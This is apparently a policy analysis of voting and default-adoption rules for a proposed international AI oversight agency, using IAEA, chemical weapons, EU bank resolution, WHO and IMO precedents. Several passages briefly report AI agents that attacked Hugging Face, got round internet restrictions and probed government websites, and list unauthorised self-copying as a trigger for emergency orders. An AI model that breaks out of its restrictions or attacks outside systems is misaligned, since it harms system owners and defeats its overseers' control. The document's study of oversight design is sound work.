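Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also choose carefully how to describe a violation. In 2003 the United States pressed the agency's secretariat to call Iran's conduct "non-compliance", hoping this would send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and didn't want a referral yet. The agency's lawyers advised the director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, that he could choose his own term, and he wrote of "breaches" instead. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance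 Reporting and the Iran Case*, found that the secretariat hadn't used "non-compliance" in any later case. He approves, because he thinks the agency's Board should take responsibility for declaring a violation. Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the agency's safeguards department, sees no difference in meaning between the two terms. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt 2009), he argues that the inconsistent language has let Iran claim that inspectors never found it non-compliant.

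Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that the Board also has no agreed definition of non-compliance. In 2004 the secretariat reported that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in experiments it hadn't declared. The Board called this a serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Goldschmidt thinks it should have, and that it didn't partly because of politics. Carlson accepts the same facts about the experiments but is more forgiving. He says that poor training and weak oversight can explain a failure to declare, and that the Board may be satisfied that a state has diverted nothing.

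### Five votes on Iran

The Board has voted on Iran repeatedly, and its decisions show how governments behave when a finding names a state.

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran was in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | For | Abstained |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran was in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | For | Against |
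| 20 November 2025 | Iran must cooperate and account for its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | For | Against |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran had not remedied its non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | For | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | The Security Council should receive a report | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | For | Against |

The 2005 figures come from the country-by-country tally in IAEA (2005). Venezuela cast the only vote against, and Russia and China abstained. For June 2025, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the totals, and *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the 19 countries that voted for the resolution. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it. The later figures come from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's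 *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

Findlay observed that support for non-compliance findings fell from one case to the next between 1991 and 2011, and took this as a sign that the Board was becoming more political. In the latest dispute with Iran, support rose from 19 members in June 2025 to 23 in September 2026. However, the three votes after June 2025 built on an existing finding, which may be easier than making one.

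The Board also treated finding a breach and acting on it as separate decisions. In 2005 it found Iran in non-compliance without setting a date for telling the Security Council, and it told the Council the following February. After the June 2025 finding, it waited almost 15 months. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting that breach needed a separate resolution. The report to the Council didn't impose any sanctions, and Russia and China could veto new ones, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

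### The June 2025 vote under three rules

The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions don't count. A majority of all 35 members would require 18 votes in favour. If the secretariat's finding took effect by default and overriding it required two-thirds of all members, it would stand unless at least 24 voted against it.

| Rule | Result in June 2025 | Effect of an abstention | Fewest states that could have reversed the result |
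|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting | Adopted, 19 to 3 | None | 8, by switching from yes to no |
| Majority of all members | Adopted, with one vote to spare | Same as a vote against | 2, by abstaining instead of voting yes |
| Default adoption with a two-thirds override | Stands, with 3 of the 24 votes needed to overturn it | Same as a vote in favour | 21, by voting no |

The finding stands under all three rules, but by very different margins. If all 13 silent members had voted no, the opponents would have had 16 votes, still eight short of an override. Under a rule requiring a majority of all members, two nervous supporters could have blocked the finding by staying silent.

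The results differ when support is weaker. With 15 votes in favour, three against and 17 members silent, a finding would pass under the IAEA's rule, fail under a majority of all members, and stand under default adoption. With ten in favour, 12 against and 13 silent, it would fail under the first two rules but still stand under default adoption, even though more governments had opposed it than supported it.

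The recount assumes that every state would vote the same way under each rule, which is doubtful. Russia said it abstained in 2005 because it found some of the resolution's assessments ambiguous, according to Iran Watch's *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution* (2005). Its abstention was a mild objection, so Russia might have voted no if the Board had counted abstentions in favour of the finding.

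### What default adoption would protect

Default adoption would make it much harder for a state's allies to block a finding, because they could no longer rely on other governments staying silent. Under the two-thirds rule, they would need 24 governments to say publicly that the inspectors were wrong.

Default adoption would also help governments that don't want to choose between powerful countries. Findlay suggests that some Board members "find refuge in abstention" because the cases have become more technical and the evidence is often ambiguous. Under default adoption, they could still abstain without causing the finding to fail.

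A default finding might also make the treatment of different countries more consistent. Goldschmidt has proposed a similar default for the IAEA, under which the Board would treat any special report from the director-general on one country as a report of non-compliance unless the report states otherwise. The Board could still decline to make a formal finding, so the proposal changes what governments presume but leaves the decision with them.

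One objection is that the secretariat would then avoid special reports and mention serious problems only in its annual survey. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because the agency would lose credibility if a problem it had played down turned out to be part of a secret programme. He adds that a report needn't lead to punishment. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance but, because Libya was cooperating, reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The next month, the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya.

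### Why a breach finding is dangerous

A finding that a state has broken the rules can do much more damage than the facts behind it, because other governments, including any already considering force, can use it to justify sanctions or an attack. In June 2025, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to find Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported that Iran announced the new plant the same day. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and UN sanctions returned that autumn through a separate procedure. The Board hadn't authorised an attack, and the timing doesn't prove that its vote caused one.

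If such a finding took effect by default, it might do so without any government having voted for it, and the accused state would quickly point this out. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) dismissed the first finding because the split vote showed "the absence of international consensus". In September 2026 an Iranian spokesman made the same argument, counting the roughly one-third of the Board that had opposed the resolution or withheld support. Iran could argue this even after 23 governments had voted against it, and its argument would be stronger against a finding that took effect because governments had not objected.

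A secretariat that declared breaches itself would also become the main target of blame. Iran's ambassador said that the September resolution had ruined confidence in the IAEA's independence and impartiality, though governments had drafted and voted for it. After the November 2025 vote, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume at sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. If the director-general had declared the breach alone, Iran could have blamed the inspectors for the accusation itself. Inspectors still need access to a country after it is accused, so they have good reason to leave the accusation to governments.

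Secret evidence makes an error harder to correct. The IAEA uses intelligence from its members, and some of it has been false. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the agency received documents purportedly showing that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger, which its staff recognised as fakes. If the staff had missed the forgery and their conclusion had taken effect by default, opponents would have needed 24 votes to overturn it, possibly from governments that weren't allowed to see the documents.

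These objections apply much less to a factual report. If the secretariat publishes the number of chips it found and the accused government's explanation, anyone can see what remains in dispute. Newspapers may still call the report an accusation, but other governments cannot cite it as a legal finding.

### An undeclared run in the United States or China

Suppose both countries have joined a treaty with the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires reporting of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, bans those above 10^24 FLOP, and allows no more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A whistleblower's tip and unusual electricity use, two of the clues the draft relies on, lead inspectors to a warehouse with 400 H100s. Damaged logs show that the chips trained one model for somewhere between 20 and 40 days.

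Sixteen of these chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 400 would need about 29 days. The run therefore used between 0.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It certainly passed the reporting threshold, which 400 chips would reach in about seven hours, but it is unclear whether it was large enough to be illegal.

If the warehouse is in Nevada, the US government might reply that a private company hid the chips without its knowledge. If it is in Guizhou, the Chinese government might say the same, or claim that American intelligence officers invented the whistleblower. Carlson's account of nuclear practice offers a sensible way to handle either reply, in which a failure to declare something shifts the burden to the state, but the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. Because certainty is rarely possible, the agency needs to conclude only that a violation is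 more likely than not.

Suppose 10 members of a 35-member council support a finding that a state has broken the rules, 12 oppose it, and 13 stay silent because they depend on that state for chips or trade. The finding would fail under the IAEA's rule, whatever the evidence, but it would stand under default adoption, as supporters of default adoption want.

If someone planted training logs on chips that had only been running an existing model, the finding would be wrong, and the accused state would need a two-thirds override to clear its name. In the September 2026 vote on Iran, the United States had 23 votes on its side, including its own, one short of the 24 needed for an override, while China had three. Votes on Iran are a poor guide to how states would vote on an American or Chinese violation, but Chinese negotiators would probably notice the difference and could conclude that only the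 United States had a realistic chance of overturning a false accusation.

The American government would have its own reasons to object. A default finding against the United States could stand even if very few governments supported it, and opponents in Congress would call the agency a foreign court. Either country could respond by shutting inspectors out. The agency would then be unable to check much of the world's most advanced AI, which would probably be worse than leaving one breach without an official finding.

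### Which breaches could still stand by default

The factual report is the safest part to adopt by default. The secretariat would send a draft to the accused government, allow 30 days for a reply, and publish the report with that reply attached. If the government refused access to the site, the secretariat could report that it could not rule out an illegal run, as is done under nuclear safeguards. The council could send the report back only if it stated a fault in the method, as with evaluation findings.

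An independent panel of lawyers would then consider whether the facts amounted to a breach. The treaty should require its members to be appointed in advance and to stay in office until they are replaced. Otherwise a state could disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did to stop appeals at the World Trade Organization. The IAEA's statute offers a weaker alternative. It lets the Board ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but only if the UN General Assembly authorises the request, which gives governments another chance to delay.

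A finding of breach could take effect by default if the panel confirmed it and the breach was on a short list in the treaty. The list might include keeping more chips outside monitored sites than the limit allows, failing to report a run above the threshold, and refusing to admit inspectors by a fixed deadline. Goldschmidt's similar list of clear nuclear violations includes failing to declare nuclear material and obstructing inspectors. Findlay doubts that any definition can settle the ambiguous cases, and believes the process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic". He is probably right about those cases, so the list should leave them out.

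In the warehouse example, the unreported run and the excess chips would be breaches by default. The council would have to vote on whether the run was illegally large, and on whether the government knew or should have known about it. A majority of those voting should be enough, so that abstentions couldn't defeat the finding. The treaty should also require the vote within 60 days of the panel's opinion. Otherwise, the accused country's allies could keep it off the agenda.

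### The accused state's vote

The accused government should be able to present evidence and question the inspectors, but it shouldn't vote. The articles of the IAEA's statute that govern the Board and safeguards don't stop a member accused of hiding nuclear material from voting, although a member normally loses its vote if it falls two years behind on its contributions. Iraq sat on the Board in 1991 when its secret weapons programme came to light.

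An AI agency would face this problem more often. The IAEA reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI council would almost certainly include the United States and China on similar grounds. A single vote can matter. If the June 2025 finding had needed a majority of all members, it would have passed with only one vote to spare.

Removing the accused state's vote wouldn't make an override harder if the agency recalculated the threshold. A two-thirds majority of 35 members is 24 votes, so an accused state that could vote would need 23 others. A two-thirds majority of the remaining 34 is also 23. The main benefit of removing the vote is that no government would help to decide its own case. The treaty would need to specify which governments count as accused, because an American company might run the chips in a Malaysian data centre. Excluding both governments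 would be fairest if the finding concerned the conduct of both.

### Consequences need their own vote

A breach finding should not lead automatically to a penalty, whether the finding took effect by default or by vote. Cutting off technical help, restricting access to chips or suspending a member's rights should require a separate council vote. The IAEA can suspend a member's rights only with a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority in the conference of all members. Findlay notes that the Board has tended to avoid even the penalties it can impose on its own, partly because the accused state might leave, as North Korea did.

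If penalties require a vote, the United States or China might break the rules and not be penalized. Automatic penalties would be a poor remedy, though, because neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets officials sanction it without a vote. Even without penalties, an official record of the breach might make chip suppliers more cautious, and it would give other governments a reason to demand more inspections.

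Those governments could also impose their own sanctions and cite the record as their reason. The treaty could provide that a default finding never entitles a member to suspend its own obligations or punish another member. This would remove a legal excuse, though it couldn't stop a government that had already decided to act.

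## Emergency restrictions

An emergency restriction is an order to stop something before investigators have settled the facts. The secretariat might order a developer to pause a training run, withdraw a model from customers, or cut a model's access to tools such as web browsers. The order need not accuse anyone of breaking the rules. Such orders should take effect by default and lapse after thirty days, and any longer restriction should require a vote.

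### What delay and error cost

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a council that needs a week to meet could not have stopped it.

Mistaken orders are expensive too. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips stay useful for four years, leaving them idle for a month wastes about $65 million, not counting sales lost to a model's delay. Withdrawing a model also hurts the customers who depend on it. Cutting the model's access to tools usually does less damage, because people can still ask it questions.

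How long a pause should last depends on what investigators learn. Suppose a pause costs $20 million a day and, if the model is dangerous, gives the developer time to prevent $10 billion of damage. At a 10% chance of danger, the pause prevents an expected $1 billion of damage, which justifies a pause of up to 50 days. If tests in the first week lower the chance of danger to 1%, the expected benefit falls to $100 million, which justifies only five more days.

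### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member state. The director-general checks the request and must warn the other government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only by a three-quarters majority of all its members and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Its discussions can't delay the inspectors.

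The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats and the threshold stays at 31, any nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting. The council later checks whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, can consider making it pay some of the costs.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A likely reason is that only a government can request one, and it has to accuse another government openly and risk finding nothing. A lack of inspectors doesn't explain it, since the OPCW can send a team to investigate an alleged chemical attack in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows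 how a vote within the 12-hour deadline would go. An AI agency's secretariat should be able to issue an emergency order without waiting for one government to accuse another.

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft treaty on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Their council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

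### A failing bank, sold overnight

EU officials have used a similar deadline for failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, can put a failing bank into resolution, for example by selling it to a healthier one, instead of letting it go through ordinary insolvency. Under EU rules, the Board sends its plan to the European Commission, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object. During the first 12 hours, the Commission can also propose that the Council of the EU object on the grounds that the plan isn't in the public interest. The member governments in the Council then decide by simple majority. The plan can take effect only if neither body objects within the 24 hours.

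Diplomats rarely work as fast as an emergency requires, so the Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016/228* (2016) has governments vote in writing and lets them use documents in a single language.

On 6 June 2017, the European Central Bank (ECB) declared that the Spanish bank Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. The next day, the Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that it had transferred the bank to Santander and that the transfer plan was in force. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the ECB reached the same conclusion about the Croatian subsidiary of Russia's Sberbank. The European Commission (2022) approved the sale of that subsidiary and its Slovenian sister bank on 1 March, so that both could open as normal the next morning. The Single Resolution Board's chair cites both cases as successes in the board's *SRM 10th anniversary Conference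 Report* (2026), and says the decisions not to intervene at other banks were equally important.

The Council of the EU can let a plan from the Single Resolution Board through by doing nothing, but the Commission must endorse it. The European Parliament's summary says that a plan takes effect within 24 hours unless the Council objects. But in 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the plan has no binding effect by itself, and that only the Commission's endorsement does. The court applied that ruling again in its *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025). The Board needs no endorsement to leave a failing bank out of resolution, as it noted after another ruling.

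An AI agency could divide approval in the same way. A few on-call technical experts, independent of the secretariat, would have to endorse each emergency order within hours, while governments that didn't respond would be counted as in favour. This would prevent one careless or overconfident official from shutting down a company alone.

The regulation also lets the Board act on a provisional valuation of the bank if there is no time for a full one. The provisional valuation must include a margin for further losses, and an independent valuer must complete a full valuation as soon as practicable. If the full valuation shows that the bank was worth more, the authorities can correct the mistake by giving some money back to creditors or owners.

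### Health measures that lapse after three months

The WHO's director-general ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, more than three years after declaring it. His expert committee had advised him to do so, citing falling deaths and high immunity, according to WHO's *Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023). Long-term "standing" recommendations followed the temporary ones issued during the emergency. The American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that the regulations set no time limit for standing recommendations, but the director-general gave these an end date.

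The polio emergency, by contrast, has lasted since 2014. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports that the committee unanimously supported another three months of temporary measures in August 2026. The virus was still spreading in Pakistan and Afghanistan, so the repeated renewals aren't evidence of abuse. But the official who issues the measures also decides whether to renew them, without a vote by member states. That is easier to accept for health advice, which governments can ignore, than for a binding order to stop training a model.

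### A pause with no end date

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical staff a much more open-ended power. Under Article IV, if monitoring of a training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", they can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until they judge it safe to continue. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has almost the same clause.

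The clause has no definition of "worrisome", no review date and no procedure for a developer to get the pause lifted. It also covers only training, so the staff couldn't use it to withdraw a released model or cut off the model's access to tools.

The power to pause a run would be too weak against the countries with the most advanced AI and too strong against everyone else. A pause would have no time limit, but the council members' veto over the technical staff's decisions also covers pauses. The United States or China could therefore end a pause on its own company's run the same day. A French or South Korean developer would not have this protection unless its government also joined the council.

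An open-ended pause order stays in force if an overloaded secretariat never reviews it, whereas a thirty-day order lapses if a deadlocked council can't agree to renew it, even if the danger remains. The draft already makes urgent changes to compute thresholds lapse after thirty days, so it is odd that it sets no time limit on a pause aimed at a single developer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

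In the months after the July attack, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
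| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | Other work on its most capable models, including running them with tools | No end date given |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the last pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

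These pauses show that a restriction can be narrow. Anthropic, for example, stopped its riskier training environments without withdrawing Claude from its customers. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. In September OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI's test is much like the one in the draft treaty, except that the developer applies it to itself.

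The scope of the September pause was also unclear. OpenAI said it covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a trained model, and "with tool-use" could apply to inference alone or to all three activities. News agencies gave different causes. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A company can leave such questions open, but an agency order would have to state exactly what it forbids and why, because other companies and governments would have to obey it.

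### An agency order over the same weeks

Suppose an agency with a council of 15 states had existed in July, and OpenAI had told it on the 20th that the company's agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. The secretariat drafts a thirty-day order that bans all companies from running cyber evaluations with large groups of agents on test systems connected to the internet. Seven states support the order, three oppose it and five stay silent. The rules require eight votes to adopt or renew an order and ten to overturn one.

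| Date | What happened | Under affirmative adoption | Under default adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents and moved to contain them | The secretariat proposes the order | The order takes effect |
| 27 July | The imaginary council meets | The order fails by one vote | The order stands, seven votes short of an override |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced its two-week pause | No order | The order is still in force |
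| 19 August | The thirty days end | No order | The order lapses unless an eighth state votes to renew it |
| 26 August | METR and other investigators published their reports | No order | The order has lapsed, or continues until 18 September |

Neither default nor affirmative adoption would have prevented the attack, which ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents. Default adoption of the order would have given thirty days of protection against a repeat. Under affirmative adoption, the order would have fallen one supporter short, and even with that supporter it would have come a week later. OpenAI was already containing its own agents, so the order would have mattered most at other companies running similar tests.

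Thirty days would have been slightly too short in this case. The investigators published their reports 37 days after 20 July, so the council would have had to vote on renewal without them. A 45-day order would solve this problem but would also make every mistaken order last longer. A better solution would be to require an interim report from the investigators by the twenty-first day, even if they still couldn't explain the agents' behaviour.

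### Immediate effect, early review and expiry

A workable treaty would list the events that justify an emergency order, instead of relying on a word like "worrisome". The list could include a model copying itself without permission, agents breaking into outside systems, and the planned release of a model that has crossed a danger level defined in the treaty. The secretariat would choose the narrowest order that deals with the danger. A similar rule requires chemical weapons inspectors to proceed in "the least intrusive manner possible".

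An emergency order would take effect as soon as the experts on call endorsed it, and the developer and all member states would receive the evidence within a day. The secretariat would have to confirm, narrow or lift the order by the third day. The council would meet by the seventh day and could overturn it. The order would lapse after thirty days unless the council voted to renew it. Governments would need domestic laws that let them enforce an order immediately, since the agency couldn't switch off a data centre itself.

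Under the earlier formula for comparing voting rules, a time limit can change which rule is better. In the second example, where F was 10, affirmative adoption was better, by 1.2 to 0.385. Suppose a wrong open-ended order would last 100 days and its harm would grow steadily over time. A thirty-day limit would cut F from 10 to 3 and the 1.2 to 0.36. Default adoption would then be slightly better, provided that thirty days is long enough for a correct order to achieve its purpose.

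That margin is too small to rely on. If expiry removed a tenth of the benefit that default adoption gets from correct orders, the 0.385 would fall to about 0.35, and affirmative adoption would be better again. Early review makes a bigger difference. If it raised the share of wrong orders that states overturn from 50% to 80%, the 0.36 would fall to 0.09. Expiry without serious review is therefore weak protection, and the council needs the evidence before its first meeting.

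Under this design, a developer could still do nothing about the problem and wait for the thirty days to run out. The treaty could discourage this by requiring the developer to submit a plan for restarting safely, and requiring the secretariat to publish its opinion of that plan before the vote on renewal.

### Renewals, rivals and armies

The polio measures show that a temporary restriction can last for years through three-month renewals. An AI agency could make this harder by requiring an affirmative vote and new evidence for each renewal. The secretariat shouldn't be able to issue a fresh order on the same facts, and the experts on call should decide whether the facts are new. After two renewals, or ninety days in all, the council would have to adopt an ordinary rule with its own end date or let the restriction lapse. The WHO made a similar change when it moved to standing recommendations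 for COVID-19. But a danger that lasted longer than ninety days would go unrestricted if the rule didn't get eight votes.

An order against one company's model also helps its rivals. A thirty-day pause on only the leading American models would erase about an eighth of the lead CAISI estimated they had over DeepSeek V4 Pro. The secretariat should therefore write its orders to cover every model with the same capability or behaviour, whoever made it. The burden would still be unequal, because the most capable models would probably trigger orders first. Withdrawal orders would also affect companies that keep their weights private more than developers of open-weight models, such as Z.ai.

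Members could partly make up for this by paying for a developer's idle chips if a later review found the order unjustified, following the example of provisional bank valuations, though no payment would restore a lost lead. The treaty should also specify who can appeal. After the Board sold Banco Popular for one euro, the bank's former investors filed about 100 legal actions. The EU's General Court dismissed the test cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Sberbank's Russian parent company didn't get a full hearing over the sale of the Croatian bank, which it owned through an Austrian company, because the judges held that the sale had affected its finances but not its legal rights. A model's developer, the developer's parent company and the owner of the data centre it uses could similarly be in three different countries.

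The agency would have the least power over military systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government protect sensitive installations during an inspection and propose alternatives to full access, but the government must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Compliance with a pause would be harder to prove, because inspectors outside a military data centre couldn't tell which model its chips were running. Scher and colleagues accept that governments may not be able to detect secret work inside a rival's military facilities, and hope that whistleblowers would report some of it.

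The objection is therefore right about systems that armed forces build and run themselves. It is weaker against orders that cover commercial models, since the July attack came from a company's agents. But a government could take over a paused commercial model and keep training it under a military label. To discourage this, an order should still apply to the model after its owner changes, and the government should have to certify that it isn't continuing the paused work. A false certificate could be hard to detect, but it would be a clear breach if discovered.

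A government whose armed forces already rely on a commercial model would resist an order to withdraw it. The treaty could let those forces keep using the model on networks with no outside connection while the developer suspends public access.

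## How the United States and China have treated default rules

Neither the United States nor China seems to have said what voting rule it would accept for an AI agency. Both have a record in other organisations where decisions can take effect through silence or inaction. But a government fighting a default rule usually dislikes the decision too, so its conduct may reveal little about its view of the rule itself. It helps to check whether the same government accepted a similar rule when it had no objection to the result.

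### A trade court without judges

The United States pressed for the World Trade Organization's automatic system because, under the earlier trade agreement, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. Since 1995, members have adopted dispute reports by negative consensus, which means a report is adopted unless members agree by consensus to reject it.

The rule's weak point is that members can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Governments appoint the judges by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The Obama administration refused one judge a second term in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, so the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals.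 The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

A government that loses a case can now appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling unadopted indefinitely. The United States did so in October 2020, after a panel ruled that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke trade rules.

The United States complained mainly that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated earlier rulings as binding precedent and invented limits on anti-dumping duties that members had never agreed to. These were not objections to automatic adoption, but automatic adoption left the United States with no realistic way to reject a ruling it thought wrong, which gave it more reason to act against the judges. An AI agency that made its decisions almost impossible to overturn could provoke the same response.

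In April 2020 China joined the European Union and others in creating a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members send appeals to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. The parties agree in advance to obey the award, so it binds them without a vote. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

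However, China made this promise only to governments that had also made it, and the United States hasn't. When a panel ruled against Chinese tariffs on American goods in 2023, China also appealed to the empty court. China's conduct suggests that it can accept binding decisions without a veto if its opponent is equally bound.

### Health rules that bind a silent government

Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind by default every country that doesn't reject them in time, and a rejection frees only the country that sends it. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a set of amendments by consensus in June 2024. These would have bound the United States if it hadn't rejected them by 19 July 2025, even though it was leaving the WHO, according to the US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). The US government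 sent its rejection on 18 July.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a joint statement published by HHS that the amendments were vague and that the public had had too little say in them. They also argued that the WHO was open to political influence, especially from China. In its announcement, HHS also claimed that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. This was wrong, because the WHO's recommendations under the regulations remain non-binding.

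The statement mentioned that the amendments would become binding regardless of the withdrawal, which is close to an objection to the default rule itself. But most of its complaints would have applied equally if the amendments had needed active consent. In 2022 the Biden administration had proposed making amendments take effect sooner by default, and members then cut the time for rejecting one from 18 months to ten, which led to the July 2025 deadline.

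The amendments took effect for most other countries that September. One country's exit does limited damage to health rules, since other governments still gain from reporting outbreaks to one another. It would do much more damage to a compute threshold. If the United States could exempt itself from a lowered threshold, many of the world's largest training runs would escape it, and China would have little reason to obey. Letting both countries opt out would therefore come close to giving each a veto.

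### The fight over silence in shipping

The United States has attacked a default rule most directly at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which writes the rules for international shipping and gives each of its 176 members one vote. The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework would set standards for ships' fuel and make ships that miss them pay into an IMO-run fund.

The framework would amend an annex to the main treaty on pollution from ships. Under Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), two-thirds of the parties present and voting must first adopt an amendment. After at least ten months, the amendment normally counts as accepted unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, have objected. It enters into force six months later. Shipping officials call this procedure tacit acceptance.

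The meeting that adopts an amendment can instead choose explicit acceptance, which requires two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the tonnage, to accept it. Ignoring tonnage, the two procedures would work as follows in a treaty with 100 parties.

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment succeeds if | Fewer than 34 parties object | At least 67 parties accept |
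| To stop it, 34 opponents must | Object formally | Do nothing |
| A silent party | Helps the amendment | Hurts it |

The same number of opponents can stop the amendment either way. The only difference is whether they have to act.

On 15 October 2025, two days before the expected vote on the framework, the United States asked for explicit acceptance. It accused the framework's supporters of using the tacit procedure to "stifle debate", according to *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* in Lloyd's List. Supporters replied that they had designed the framework around tacit acceptance and that nobody had questioned this until then. According to the IMO's website, most amendments under the explicit procedure never entered into force.

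The text also contained fixed dates that assumed the timetable for tacit acceptance, as BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, thought a slower procedure might have left some requirements with start dates that had already passed.

Governments never voted on the American request. According to LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry, the drafting group wrote both options into the text, but Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. CIMAC (2025), an engine industry association, reported that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The period for objections never began because the members hadn't adopted anything.

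Tacit acceptance might not have been enough to save the framework. If everyone who opposed the delay had voted to adopt the framework and everyone who supported the delay had voted no, it would have received 46% of the votes, well short of the two-thirds it needed.

### Was the American objection about the rule?

The United States had plenty of reasons to oppose the framework under any voting rule. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) argue in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* that the country objects less to taxing shipping than to taxes that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. They put the cost at only about $15 per American a year by 2030. American diplomats had walked out of talks on the framework in April 2025, six months before they challenged the acceptance procedure. Shipping Telegraph reported that in the week before the October meeting, the United States threatened countries that supported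 the framework with visa restrictions and extra port fees, and their officials with sanctions.

The IMO's routine work also suggests that policy is the main motive. BIMCO says that members always use tacit acceptance for changes to the pollution treaty, which are usually uncontroversial, and that the procedure has been the norm for 50 years.

But the United States has since made a more principled argument. In a March 2026 paper, it called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", as Shipping Telegraph (2026) reported. The argument is reasonable even if the United States has other motives. A worldwide charge on ships is a new policy with large costs, and one could accept silence as consent to technical updates but still want governments to opt in to such a charge. The argument's weakness is that silence would count only after two-thirds of those voting had adopted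 the framework.

Marco Sylvester, an American official, warned in February that decisions without explicit acceptance threatened the IMO's future, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). His warning suggests that the U.S. objection may now extend beyond this framework.

The pollution treaty already let the United States exempt itself from the amendment by declaring that it didn't accept it, but this wouldn't have helped much. Other parties would then have treated American ships as ships of a non-party for that amendment, and the treaty requires them to treat such ships no better than their own ships. American importers would also still have used foreign ships that had to pay. An AI company could be in a similar position if its government rejected an agency's rule but the countries where it sold its models enforced it.

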